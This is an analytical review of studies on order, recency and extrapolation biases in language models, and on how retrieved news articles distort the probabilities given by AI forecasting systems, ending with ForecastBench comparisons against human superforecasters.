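Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose a rule that would produce this pattern. After a message suggests an answer, the log-odds of that answer (the logarithm of its odds against another answer) equal the old log-odds times a weight w, plus a term for the message. Bayes' rule requires w = 1. On arithmetic questions, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested. If the rule applies again to each new message, then after two messages

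log-odds = w² × (starting log-odds) + w × (first message) + (second message)

With w = 0.5, the first message counts half as much as the second. The starting log-odds, which include any base rate the model was using, count a quarter as much as they should.

Training may explain why models favour both the latest and the first items. According to *Lost in the Middle* (2025), a model learns to favour recent text because many training tasks depend on it. The advantage of the first item seems to come partly from reading strictly from left to right. When the researchers trained two other networks to recall lists, the one that read from left to right recalled the beginning almost perfectly, while the one that read in both directions did not favour the beginning.

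Almost all of this work measures which answer a model chooses, but Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked for probabilities in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They gave a model up to 16 experimental results and asked how likely a related hypothesis was, for example that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain cancer cell line. They then reordered the same results and found that Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, gave extra weight to those early in the list.

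The order of the results carried no information in that test, so if two orders lead to different probabilities, at least one of the probabilities is wrong. The researchers trained three versions of Qwen3 on the task. The version with the strongest preference for early evidence favoured it by about 1 deciban, enough to move an estimate from 50% to about 56%. Letting the model reason in writing before it answered cut the preference by about half a deciban.

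*Elicitation Matters* (2026) compares a language model with a Gaussian process, a standard way of estimating an unknown curve from a few measured points. The order of the points changed the language model's final estimate but not the Gaussian process's.

Order also matters when the items are answer options. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, tested ten models built to pick one option from a list and return a probability for each. They asked every question with the options in several orders and counted it as solved only if the model was right every time. By this standard, the models lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy on a set of hard questions. OpenAI's system lost 2.2% on a task with 4 options and 55.8% on the same task with 151.

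The growth from 2.2% to 55.8% is hard to interpret because the researchers used as many orders as there were options, which makes the test stricter for longer lists. A model with an independent 99.5% chance of being right in each order would lose about 1.5% of its accuracy over 4 orders and about 53% over 151, even though position had the same effect on each answer. The study is therefore better evidence that order matters than that it matters more in long lists, and it does not show whether early or late options benefit.

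Liu and colleagues found a way to remove the effect in models of this kind. They changed the model so that it processes each option alongside the question but without access to the other options, which makes the order irrelevant. Applying the change to an already trained model lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, while training with it from the start did not lower accuracy on average. This method would not suit a list of evidence, where a reader often has to compare one item with another.

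Zhao and colleagues found strong recency in GPT-3, but this can no longer be assumed of language models in general. Position still affects answers, though the favoured position depends on the model, the task and the wording. A researcher testing the effect of vividness or dates has to rotate the order of the items, because a fixed order could add to that effect or hide it.

### The newest date

Ranking newer pages higher can improve search results, since an old page on train times is useless. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether a date affects a model's ranking even when the date is made up.

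The researchers used 129 search queries from two public test collections. For each query, an ordinary keyword search supplied 100 passages, and the model ranked them by relevance. They then added an invented publication date to the start of each passage. The top-ranked passage got 1 January 1926, the next got 1927, and so on up to 2025 for the last. The model then ranked the passages again.

All seven models moved newer-looking passages up the ranking. The table shows how much later the average date of the top ten passages was after the second ranking.

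| Model | 2021 collection | 2022 collection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.2 years | 3.0 years |
| GPT-4 | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 years | 1.4 years |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.8 years | 2.2 years |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0 years | 2.8 years |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |

The largest shift was 4.78 years, and the effect was smaller in the larger model of each open family. Single passages moved by as many as 95 places, but the averages were between 1.8 and 5.3 places.

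A shift of 4.78 years is modest for this test. If the dates alone had determined the ranking, the list would have reversed and the top ten would have become 90 years newer. The top ten also started with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that entered it from below had to make it newer. If the passages in 10th and 21st place swap for any reason, the average rises by 1.1 years. A model that ignored the dates but ranked the passages slightly differently the second time would therefore have seemed to favour recent content. The researchers could have measured this effect by also giving every passage the same date.

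They also tested pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. After the model picked one, the researchers dated its choice 1980 and the other passage 2025. Adding the dates reversed up to 25% of choices on average. This test is more direct, but it has a similar gap, because no run gave the chosen passage the newer date. A model with a weak preference between two equally good passages might have switched regardless of which one had the newer date.

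Even a clean version of these tests would measure how models rank items, not how they judge probability. A model could put the newest article at the top of a list and still give it no extra weight in a forecast. Ranking matters to forecasters mainly because it can determine which news articles a forecasting model reads. Fitch's study of Gemma 4 comes a little closer, since labels on the two documents had about four times the effect of their order. However, one label described an official guideline and the other a fresh team update, so they differed in authority as well as newness.

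Testing how dates affect a model's probability judgements requires a quantity that hardly changes over time. Suppose two surveys of equal size asked adults whether they are left-handed, and one found 9% and the other 12%. The share of left-handed people changes little from year to year, so the best estimate from these surveys is 10.5%, whichever is newer. An experimenter could write four prompts, presenting the surveys in both orders and giving each survey the later date once in each order. Averaging over the two orders would isolate the effect of the date. If the model's estimate were closer to 12% when the 12% survey had the later date, that would be a distortion. The same result for opinion polls might be good judgement, because opinions can change between polls.

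### The last number in a series

With a series of numbers, a researcher can calculate how much the latest item should count. The usual test series follows the rule

x(t) = r × x(t−1) + noise

In a number series where each value is a fraction r of the previous one plus a random number that averages zero, the best forecast of the next value is r times the last one. With r = 0.2 and a last value of 10, the forecast is 2. If r is 0, every value is random and the last one doesn't help with forecasting. If r is 1, the series is a random walk, and the best forecast is the last value itself.

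In a series that averages zero and has a correlation of 0.2 between successive values, the best forecast after a value of 10 is 2. A forecaster who extrapolates gives the last value too much weight. One who treats the correlation as 0.6, for example, would forecast 6. The extrapolator would also misjudge probabilities. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, the chance that the next value is above zero is about 54%, but the extrapolator would put it at 62%.

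Economists often detect this mistake without estimating the weight directly. Each round, the forecaster predicts the next value and the one after it. Every value therefore gets two forecasts, an early one and a later one made with one more number in hand. The change between them is the forecast revision. The forecast error is the actual value minus the later forecast. The test fits a line to many rounds:

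forecast error = a + b × forecast revision

If the forecaster used the new number correctly, the revision does not predict the error, and b is zero. A negative b means overreaction, because the outcome tends to fall below the forecast after the forecaster raises it.

Suppose r is 0.2 and the last two values are 0 and 10. A correct forecaster raises the prediction for the next value from 0 to 2. The average outcome is also 2, so the average error is zero. A forecaster who treats r as 0.6 raises the prediction from 0 to 6, and the outcome is on average 4 below the forecast. Over many rounds, this forecaster's slope would be about −0.52.

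### Stock returns

Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, looked for extrapolation in a harder setting. They used about 1,300 weekly contests from the website Forcerank, where people had ranked ten stocks by how well they expected each to do the following week. The researchers gave GPT-4o the returns of the same stocks over the previous twelve weeks, without names or dates, and asked it to rank them on the same basis.

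They then estimated how much each past week's return influenced the rankings. A return 5 percentage points higher in the latest week moved a stock up by about 1.9 places in GPT-4o's ranking and 0.6 places in the human ranking. For GPT-4o, the latest week counted 13 times as much as the week before it. In the actual returns, the latest week had no reliable relation to the next one, and high returns in the three weeks before the latest went with slightly lower returns in the next week. The stocks that GPT-4o favoured through extrapolation therefore tended to do worse.

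The comparison with people is a little unfair, because the human players could read the news and GPT-4o had only twelve numbers per stock. The ranking task also required GPT-4o to order the stocks even if the numbers gave no basis for doing so. But GPT-4o stated fairly high confidence in its rankings, 73% on average. It also extrapolated when Chen and colleagues showed it price charts instead of numbers, and when they asked it about the whole American stock market. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to the market question had a correlation of 0.78 with GPT-4o's.

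When the researchers asked ChatGPT which biases affect investors who use past returns, its list included extrapolation, recency bias and the availability heuristic. It could also summarise the evidence that short-term returns tend to reverse, so a lack of knowledge did not cause the extra weight it gave to recent returns.

### Artificial series

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, tested the open model Qwen3-32B on series for which the best forecast is known. They copied a 2023 experiment in which Afrouzi and colleagues showed people 40 values of a series and asked for forecasts over 40 rounds. Gao and colleagues used six values of r and noise with a standard deviation of 20.

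The slopes were negative for every value of r, ranging from −0.456 when r was 0 to −0.260 when r was 1. People in the original experiment had also overreacted most to series with no memory and least to random walks, so the model's pattern was close to the human one.

| r | Slope, original Qwen3-32B | Slope, after fine-tuning | Slope from correct forecasts plus random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.456 | −0.073 | −0.50 |
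| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.059 | −0.48 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.068 | −0.44 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.045 | −0.38 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.003 | −0.32 |
| 1.0 | −0.260 | −0.027 | −0.26 |

The last column is a calculation, not a measurement, and it is a reason for caution. The later forecast appears on both sides of the regression. If it is too high by accident, the revision goes up and the error goes down, which makes the slope negative even if the forecaster never gives the latest value too much weight. Suppose a forecaster's predictions are correct on average but include random errors with standard deviation s, unrelated to the series. The slope is then

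b = −s² / (400r² + 2s²)

where 400 is the square of the noise's standard deviation. With s = 15, this gives the numbers in the last column, which are very close to Qwen3-32B's.

Qwen3-32B may not have been merely erratic, since it gave too much weight to recent stock returns in a separate test and its answers at temperature zero hardly vary from run to run. The slopes alone don't show whether a model follows the latest number or makes large errors of other kinds. Fitting the forecasts directly to the last value would separate these cases. When r = 0, the weight on that value should be zero, and any positive weight would be extrapolation.

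Igoe and colleagues applied a similar idea to the stated probabilities in their biology benchmark. They checked whether each new result changed the models' odds for the hypothesis by as much as the outcomes justified. A slope of 1 means the updates were the right size, and a smaller slope means they were too large. All the models scored below 1. Qwen3 without written reasoning scored 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored higher but still overreacted. Random variation in the stated probabilities would also lower the slope. The measure covers every new result, whatever its place in the list, so it is stronger evidence of general overreaction than of recency.

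### What fine-tuning changed

Gao and colleagues then tried to train the overreaction away. They made about 30,000 practice questions from new random series and paired each with the mathematically best forecast. To preserve the model's other abilities, they froze its original parameters and trained a small set of added ones. The training cost a few hundred dollars. On test series the model had not seen, the slopes fell to between −0.073 and −0.003, and none differed significantly from zero. Instructions in the prompt had changed the slopes much less.

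Because of the problem with the regression, the spread of the forecasts is a better check. When r is 0, the best forecast is always 0, so a good forecaster's predictions should not vary. As r rises, they should vary more. The table compares the standard deviation of the model's one-step forecasts with that of the best possible forecasts.

| r | Best possible | Original Qwen3-32B | After fine-tuning |
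|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.4 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 |

The model did well across values of r, which is good evidence that it learned something general. It seems to estimate from the 40 numbers how strongly the series depends on its past, and to weight the last value accordingly. If it had only learned to make smaller forecasts, it would have done well for some values of r and badly for others.

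The two-step forecasts improved less. When r is 0, they should always be 0, but they averaged 3.0 with a standard deviation of 21.2 before fine-tuning, and 6.0 with a standard deviation of 12.1 afterwards. Noisy two-step forecasts make the revisions larger, which pulls the slope towards zero, so part of the improvement in the slopes may come from the model's remaining errors.

All the test series came from the same six values of r as the practice series, with the same average and noise. A stronger test would use r = 0.5 or 0.9, or a series that fluctuates around 300 instead of 0. A model that had learned to estimate the process from the numbers should still forecast well, but one that had learned to pull its forecasts towards zero would fail badly on the series around 300.

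Nobody knows the best forecast for real stocks, so Gao and colleagues used the actual return in the following month as the target. They gave Qwen3-32B twelve monthly returns for companies in the S&P 500 index, without names or dates, and asked for the thirteenth. The original model's forecast rose by 0.394 percentage points for each extra point of return in the latest month, and by 0.111 for each extra point in the month before. The researchers trained the model on returns from 2001 to 2011, used 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop, and tested it on 2016 to 2024. After training, the weight on the latest month was −0.120, so a higher return in that month lowered the forecast.

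The change of sign goes further than correcting the model's extrapolation would require. In the test years, the actual returns had a weight of only −0.048 on the latest month, which was barely distinguishable from zero. The original model's weight was too high by about 0.44, and the trained model's was too low by about 0.07. This is a big improvement, but the remaining error suggests that the model learned a reversal pattern from its training years and applied it more strongly than later years justified. The training years include the crash of 2008 and the rebound of 2009, when many of the worst-hit stocks recovered sharply, which may have taught the model to expect large reversals.

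Fine-tuning also made the average forecast worse. The original model predicted an average return of 1.1% a month, which matched the actual average in the test years, while the fine-tuned model predicted 2.9%. However, stocks with higher forecasts now tended to earn higher returns, whereas the original model's higher forecasts had tended to go with lower returns. A forecast one percentage point higher still went with a return only 0.14 points higher, so the differences between the fine-tuned model's forecasts were about seven times too large.

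## News articles supplied to forecasting models

Models made the stock forecasts from numbers alone, but most forecasting questions depend on events too recent to appear in a model's training data. Developers therefore retrieve news articles and add them to the prompt. The articles supply facts the model lacks, but each step of this process can also give more weight to the most heavily reported possibilities.

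### From question to forecast

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) describes a design that later systems have followed. Lu and Zhang (2026) built a version of it in *The Corroboration Illusion* and printed their prompts, so each step can be examined. An invented example is the question "Will the finance minister resign before 1 July?", asked on 1 May about a minister who failed to declare a loan.

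The model first writes search queries. Lu and Zhang used five, plus the question itself. Queries such as "finance minister resignation" and "minister undeclared loan" name the outcome or the scandal, so they match articles that discuss a resignation. A query such as "how long ministers last after a scandal" would find something closer to a base rate, but the instructions don't require one.

The system then retrieves the articles closest in meaning to the queries. Lu and Zhang took the top 20 from a collection of 17.4 million, using only articles from the 60 days before the forecast date. The cut-off guards against lookahead bias, in which a model appears skilled because it has seen the outcome. Lu and Zhang dated each article by when a web crawler collected it, because the articles' own dates ran from 1995 to 2029.

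The 60-day window also excludes older cases, such as ministers who survived similar scandals. Because of reporting bias, few articles describe ministers staying in office. Duplicate articles make the imbalance worse. Lu and Zhang removed articles that shared a web address, but an agency report that thirty newspapers print has thirty addresses and could fill all 20 places.

The choice of articles in a collection is another filter. According to *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), agents limited to a fixed collection cannot use evidence that its creators did not gather. The benchmark therefore also lets agents search the live web, restricted to material from before the forecast date. This gives them more to choose from, but the web also has far more pages about the scandal than about ministers in general.

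Next, a model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and the system keeps up to ten articles that score at least 4. *ForecastBench* (2024), a regularly renewed set of forecasting questions, has a news-reading baseline with a similar threshold. But a relevant article may be poor evidence. An opinion column calling for the minister to resign would score highly even if it contained no new facts, while an article on how earlier governments handled such scandals might score 3 and be excluded. The model also rates each article separately, so it doesn't detect when one repeats another.

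The model then condenses each article into at most eight bullet points. The instructions require specific details and discourage vague statements. But a sentence such as "some colleagues believe the minister may step down" is vague because the reporter doesn't know what will happen, and removing the vagueness makes speculation look like fact. The instructions also don't tell the model to record which newspaper an article came from or whether it relies on another report.

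Finally, the model receives the summaries with the question, writes at least three reasons for each answer, rates their strength and gives a probability. It does this five times, and the system takes the median. If the answers are 22%, 35%, 38%, 40% and 70%, the median is 38%, and it would still be 38% if the highest answer were 45%. But all five runs use the same summaries, so if these raise every answer by ten points, the median also rises by ten points.

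The AIA Forecaster, a newer system that *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (2026) uses for comparison, combines the forecasts from several runs with a supervising model instead of a median. The supervisor reads the runs' reasoning and can search further to resolve disagreements. The runs may not disagree, however, if they all relied on the same story.

### How much an article is worth

Suppose that 15% of ministers in this position resign in time. Newspapers speculate about a resignation in 90% of the cases in which the minister goes and in 75% of the cases in which the minister stays. The second figure is high because people mostly write forecasting questions about ministers who are already in trouble. One speculative article is therefore only 1.2 times as likely if the minister is going to resign (90/75). By Bayes' rule,

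odds after reading = odds before reading × 1.2^k

where k is the number of independent articles, meaning articles whose writers each had their own grounds for speculating.

If one article raises the probability of an event from 15% to 17.5%, ten independent articles of equal strength would raise it to 52%. If nine of the ten only repeat the first, the probability should still be 17.5%, but a model that treats all ten as independent will answer 52%.

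The content of news articles can matter far more than their number. One article reporting that a minister's office has confirmed the minister handed in a resignation letter justifies a forecast close to 100% that the minister will leave office. Nine more articles reporting the same thing add only some reassurance that the first was not mistaken.

A researcher could test for this distortion without knowing the true probability by giving a model one agency report about the minister, and then the same report as printed in ten newspapers. The model's two estimates should be almost the same, so a consistently higher second estimate would be a distortion. No published study seems to have run this test with real news articles.

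### Ten snippets per question

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, compared forecasts with and without news. They collected about 10,000 questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, websites where people bet on or forecast future events, and filtered out trivial ones such as a daily coin flip. They drew 150 of the remaining 392 questions, 25 from each of six categories. All the questions dated from January to July 2025, after the models' training data ended.

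GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered each question twice. The second time, the prompt also contained up to ten news snippets from a search that used the question as the query. Karkar and Chopra removed snippets published after the question's creation date. The table shows the percentage of correct yes-or-no answers.

| Category | Four-model average, no news | Four-model average, with news | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, with news |
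|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63 | 49 | 52 | 56 |
| Finance | 47 | 59 | 56 | 60 |
| Geopolitics | 85 | 80 | 84 | 84 |
| Politics | 67 | 68 | 64 | 72 |
| Sports | 52 | 59 | 52 | 56 |
| Technology | 68 | 58 | 68 | 68 |

All four models did better on finance questions when given news. Every model except GPT-5 did worse on entertainment and technology questions. Average accuracy over all 150 questions hardly changed, at 63.7% without news and 62.2% with it.

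The differences between categories are uncertain. Each model answered only 25 questions per category, so one question is worth 4 percentage points, and an accuracy near 60% has a margin of error of about 19 points. Averaging over the four models helps less than it might seem, because they all answered the same questions with the same snippets. One misleading article about a film could have caused all four to get the same question wrong.

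The reported Brier scores are even less reliable. GPT-4.1 supposedly scored 0.40 on geopolitics without news while getting 88% of the answers right. A correct answer scores at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1, so the average at that accuracy cannot exceed 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. The calculation may have used the model's confidence in a "no" answer as its probability of "yes".

Karkar and Chopra attribute the losses partly to recency bias, meaning too much weight on the most recently dated information. Their example is a question from 11 June 2025 about whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news, the model gave a probability of 34% and answered "no", which was correct. With snippets that described the index as "flirting with 6000" and reported that strategists were raising their targets, it gave 54% and wrongly answered "yes".

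The model's written reasoning suggests another explanation. Without news, the model did not know the level of the index, so it estimated a chance of 25–40% if the index was between 5,900 and 5,980, and 50–65% if it was already at 6,000 or above. The snippets then showed that the index was close to 6,000. The model's answer of 54% is within the range it had already given for that level, so much of the rise may have come from learning where the index stood.

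The 54% was probably still too high. In its reasoning, the model put the chance that the index would rise at least 0.8% in two days at 45–55%. If daily changes have a standard deviation of 1%, roughly the long-run figure, the chance is about 29%. The excited headlines may have raised the model's estimate, but it might have misjudged the base rate without them. Giving the model only the index's latest closing level would show whether the headlines mattered.

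The position of the snippets may also be a cause, because Karkar and Chopra always put them at the end of the prompt, where some models give text extra weight.

They also describe models giving too much weight to rumours. Their example is a question from April 2025 about whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. According to the main text, a model switched from a correct "no" to a wrong "yes" after reading the news. But in the printed record of that run, the model answered "no" both times, and its probability of "yes" rose from 12% to 42%. Some increase was reasonable, because the snippets included reports that American tariffs had already reached 125% or 145%, which was apparently new information for the model.

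The volume of coverage had its clearest effect on a question about whether applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. They did, and without news the model gave this a probability of 58%. The news search returned mostly articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, a much more widely reported event with the same initials. The model took the question to be about the show and lowered its estimate to 35%.

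Karkar and Chopra give one example of each kind of failure but do not count how often each occurred. The examples show that news can mislead a model, but not that recency bias caused the lower scores on entertainment and technology.

### Forecasts that rise with the number of articles

Lu and Zhang ran a larger test on real news, although with much weaker models. They took 500 questions from *ForecastBench*, all originally from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Of these questions, 15% resolved yes. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They also tested Hermes 3, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

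News made both models' scores worse. Qwen's average forecast rose from 33% to 49%, and its Brier score went from 0.159 to 0.250, the same as for answering 50% every time. Splitting the score into two parts shows what went wrong:

Brier score = (average forecast − share that happened)² + variance of the errors

Error here means the forecast minus the outcome. The first part measures how far the forecasts are too high or too low overall, and the second covers everything else. The last two columns below are calculated from Lu and Zhang's figures.

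| Model and setting | Average forecast | Brier score | From the overall gap | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no news | 33% | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.127 |
| Qwen, with news | 49% | 0.250 | 0.116 | 0.134 |
| Qwen, with news and a cautious prompt | 39% | 0.184 | 0.058 | 0.126 |
| Hermes, no news | 42% | 0.192 | 0.073 | 0.119 |
| Hermes, with news | 48% | 0.226 | 0.109 | 0.117 |

With news, the models' forecasts were much too high overall. The rise in the average forecast explains about nine tenths of the worsening in Qwen's score and all of it in Hermes's. The articles did contain useful information, and with them both models were slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The chance that Qwen gave a higher forecast to a randomly chosen question that resolved yes than to a randomly chosen one that resolved no rose from 70.7% without news to 72.2% with it. For Hermes,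 it rose from 71.9% to 75.0%.

Qwen's average forecast also depended on how many articles passed the relevance filter. It was 20% for questions with no articles and 46% for those with three to five. A model that counts articles would produce this pattern, but the groups contain different questions, and events that get more coverage may be more likely. To rule this out, Lu and Zhang would need to show how often the questions in each group resolved yes.

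A better comparison keeps the questions the same. Lu and Zhang had the model make one forecast from each article and one with no article, then took the median. Qwen's Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222, which was still worse than with no news. The improvement suggests that part of the damage came from putting many articles into one prompt, although the forecast without news may also have pulled the median down.

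Coverage is the most natural explanation for the higher forecasts, but Qwen's average with news was almost exactly 50%, which one would also expect if the ten summaries had merely confused the model. Questions on which the model started above 50% would help to separate these explanations, because heavy coverage of an event should raise those forecasts further, while confusion should lower them towards 50%. Another possible explanation is a general tendency to answer "yes". Researchers could test for this by asking instead whether the minister will still be in office on 1 July. News about the scandal should lower that forecast, but a tendency to say "yes" would raise it.

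Lu and Zhang also give examples of real articles that badly misled the model, such as reports of an apology letter from Volodymyr Zelensky to Donald Trump. They suggest that the model treats any article on the topic as strong evidence. This explanation fits the overall rise, but a few examples can't show how common the mistake is.

To correct overestimates, the cautious prompt warns the model that most such questions resolve no and that news discussion of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen. It also tells the model to rely heavily on base rates and to move far from them only for concrete, confirmed developments. With this prompt, Qwen's average forecast fell from 49% to 39%, and its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.184.

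The improvement can't be credited to the warning about coverage alone, because Lu and Zhang also raised the relevance threshold from 4 to 5 and halved the maximum number of articles to five. A model that learns from the prompt that most questions resolve no will also lower its forecasts, even if it gives coverage as much weight as before. Running the cautious prompt without any news would have shown how much of the improvement came from that hint. Even with these changes, Qwen's forecasts were worse than with the ordinary prompt and no news, and its average forecast was still far above 15%.

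### Forecasters that keep a running estimate

Newer systems let the model search for information, read the results and choose what to search for next. Some also make it keep a belief state, a written record of its current probability and the reasons for it.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a forecasting agent that runs for up to ten steps. At each step, the model updates a belief state (its probability, its confidence, the evidence on each side and the open questions), then chooses its next action. Murphy compared this agent with one that had the same tools but no belief state, on 400 questions from *ForecastBench*. Half the questions came from prediction markets or forecasting sites, and for these the prompt included the market price or the site's crowd forecast, which is already a good estimate.

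The table converts Murphy's results for those 200 questions into approximate Brier scores. Simply repeating the crowd's figure would have scored about 0.034.

| Model | Without a belief state | With a belief state |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.038 | 0.041 |

Without a belief state, all three models did worse than the estimate already in their prompts. They may have given too much weight to news and moved away from a good estimate. But runs that failed to submit a forecast may also have hurt the scores. Murphy left another model, Kimi K2.5, out of the comparison because it seldom submitted a forecast without a belief state, and its failed runs counted as forecasts of 50%.

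With a belief state, both Gemini models did much better, while GPT-5.4 did slightly worse, possibly by chance. Murphy doesn't know why the models differed. The Gemini forecasts also varied far less from run to run. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation fell from 9.4 to 3.0 percentage points. The belief state may have just steadied the forecasts, or it may have led to better searches.

One of Murphy's examples shows how widely reported news can mislead an agent on a narrow question. The agent had to forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. In one run, it gave 5% after its first search, reasoning that attempts to rename places usually fail. It then read about the order and about Google Maps changing its label, and raised its forecast to 65%. The forecast stayed there through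 seven more steps of inconclusive research. Just before submitting, the agent concluded that WorldAtlas used fixed map images that staff had to edit by hand, and cut its forecast to 28%. The site did not make the change in time.

The other four runs missed this point, and the five forecasts averaged 57%. Averaging did not remove the error because most of the runs shared it. However, seven more steps of reading on the same topic did not raise the 65%, so at least this run did not keep adding weight for repeated coverage.

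Murphy also tried replacing the model's own updates with a formula. For each search result, a model rated how typical it would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, and the ratio of the two ratings gave the result a weight. The formula was

final log-odds = starting log-odds + α × (sum of the logarithms of the weights)

If the results were independent and the weights were accurate, α should be 1. Murphy explains that a smaller α compensates for overlapping evidence, which the sum would otherwise count several times. In the invented example of ten copies of one article, an α of 0.1 would give the right answer.

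On 80 questions, the best α was 0.05 when the model rated each search result without considering earlier findings, and 0.35 in the best-performing version, which did consider them. These values suggest that search results overlap heavily, although a small α also corrects for crude ratings. Even the best-performing version did worse than letting the model update its own probability.

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses a belief state to limit the build-up of articles in its prompt. When the agent finishes a line of research, it writes down its probability, conclusions, evidence and remaining questions. The system then deletes the raw search results, and the agent continues from the question and its notes. Duplicate copies of an agency report therefore do not stay in the prompt, though the agent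 could still list the same fact twice in its notes.

Adding this to an open model, Qwen3.6-35B, without further training improved its Brier score on 126 Polymarket questions from 0.221 to 0.193. Chai and colleagues then trained the model. Another model, which did not know the outcome, graded each stretch of research. One of the 15 grading criteria was that the agent should not count related reports as independent support. They trained two versions with different algorithms, PPO and GRPO, and compared the forecasts in each agent's first and last sets of notes.

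| Questions | PPO, first | PPO, last | GRPO, first | GRPO, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench (229) | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.176 | 0.183 |
| FutureX (53) | 0.153 | 0.133 | 0.121 | 0.116 |
| Polymarket (126) | 0.177 | 0.147 | 0.187 | 0.153 |

In five of the six comparisons, the forecasts improved as the research went on. In the sixth, GRPO's score on *ForecastBench* got slightly worse while its average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9%. Overweighting each new article could cause this pattern, but so could other mistakes.

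Two of their examples suggest where some of the improvement came from. One question was whether Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in the week of 31 August 2026. The agent found a report of a daily high of $189.33 and gave a 98% probability. It later learned that only prices after the question's creation counted, and it found a market price that favoured "no". Its forecast fell in stages to 45%, and the answer was no.

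In the other example, an agent gave only a 4% chance that a character in a television episode would say "leprechaun", because the word is rare. It then read that a central character was half leprechaun and raised its forecast to about 95%, and a character did say the word. Again, the agent had found the market price and used it. Part of the improvement therefore comes from copying other forecasters and is not evidence that the agent weighs news well.

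### Evidence on stronger models

Lu and Zhang found the large overall rise in forecasts in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and they note that larger models may be more sceptical. Karkar and Chopra's results are consistent with this. GPT-5 was the strongest of their four models and the only one to improve overall when given news, from 94 correct answers out of 150 to 99. Its accuracy did not fall in any category, but the overall gain of five answers could easily be chance.

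Stronger models can still be overconfident after research. In Chai and colleagues' test on Polymarket questions, GPT-5.5 was more than 80% confident in about a third of its forecasts, and 79% of these were right. Market prices implied more than 80% confidence on 45% of the questions, and 95% of those forecasts were right. The 79% figure is based on only about 43 forecasts, so it has a margin of error of about 12 points. The overconfidence could also have causes other than news coverage.

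Chai and colleagues checked 150 research runs by advanced agents on 30 live questions. Some agents overstated evidence, and some changed their probabilities without enough support. Runs with these errors reached the right answer about as often as runs without them. Accuracy on a few dozen questions can therefore fail to reveal poor handling of evidence.

Nobody seems to have directly measured whether current frontier models give a possibility too much weight because many articles discuss it. Researchers could test this with *FutureSim* (2026), which replays 88 days of news for agents such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, releasing about 244,000 articles on their original dates. They could look for days when many newspapers repeated an old story without adding facts, and check whether the agents' forecasts changed.

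## Forecasting accuracy and what it can show about the distortion

Public leaderboards score models on thousands of questions, and the best scores now roughly match those of skilled human forecasters. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. Models with such scores could still give much extra weight to vivid or recent events, because an average over many questions can hide a large error on a few of them, and some of the best scores may depend heavily on market prices in the prompt.

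### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which supplied the questions for several of the studies of news articles. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe how it worked in October 2025 in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Every two weeks, models give probabilities for 500 new yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software writes from public data series, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual in a certain month. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. Nobody knows the answers when the models make their forecasts, so the answers can't be in any model's training text.

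The human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. They answered their questions in July 2024, and most models have answered other questions since then. To compare forecasters who faced different questions, the Institute adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. On a market question, it measures difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due:

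adjusted score = (forecast − outcome)² − (market price − outcome)²

If the market price implied a 30% chance, a model forecast 20%, and the event did not happen, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the model did better than the market. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates the difficulty from the forecasts. The Institute then rescales the results to resemble ordinary Brier scores.

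In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower scores are better. The median forecast of ordinary members of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and a linear projection had them matching the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the gap had narrowed to 0.017 by January 2026.

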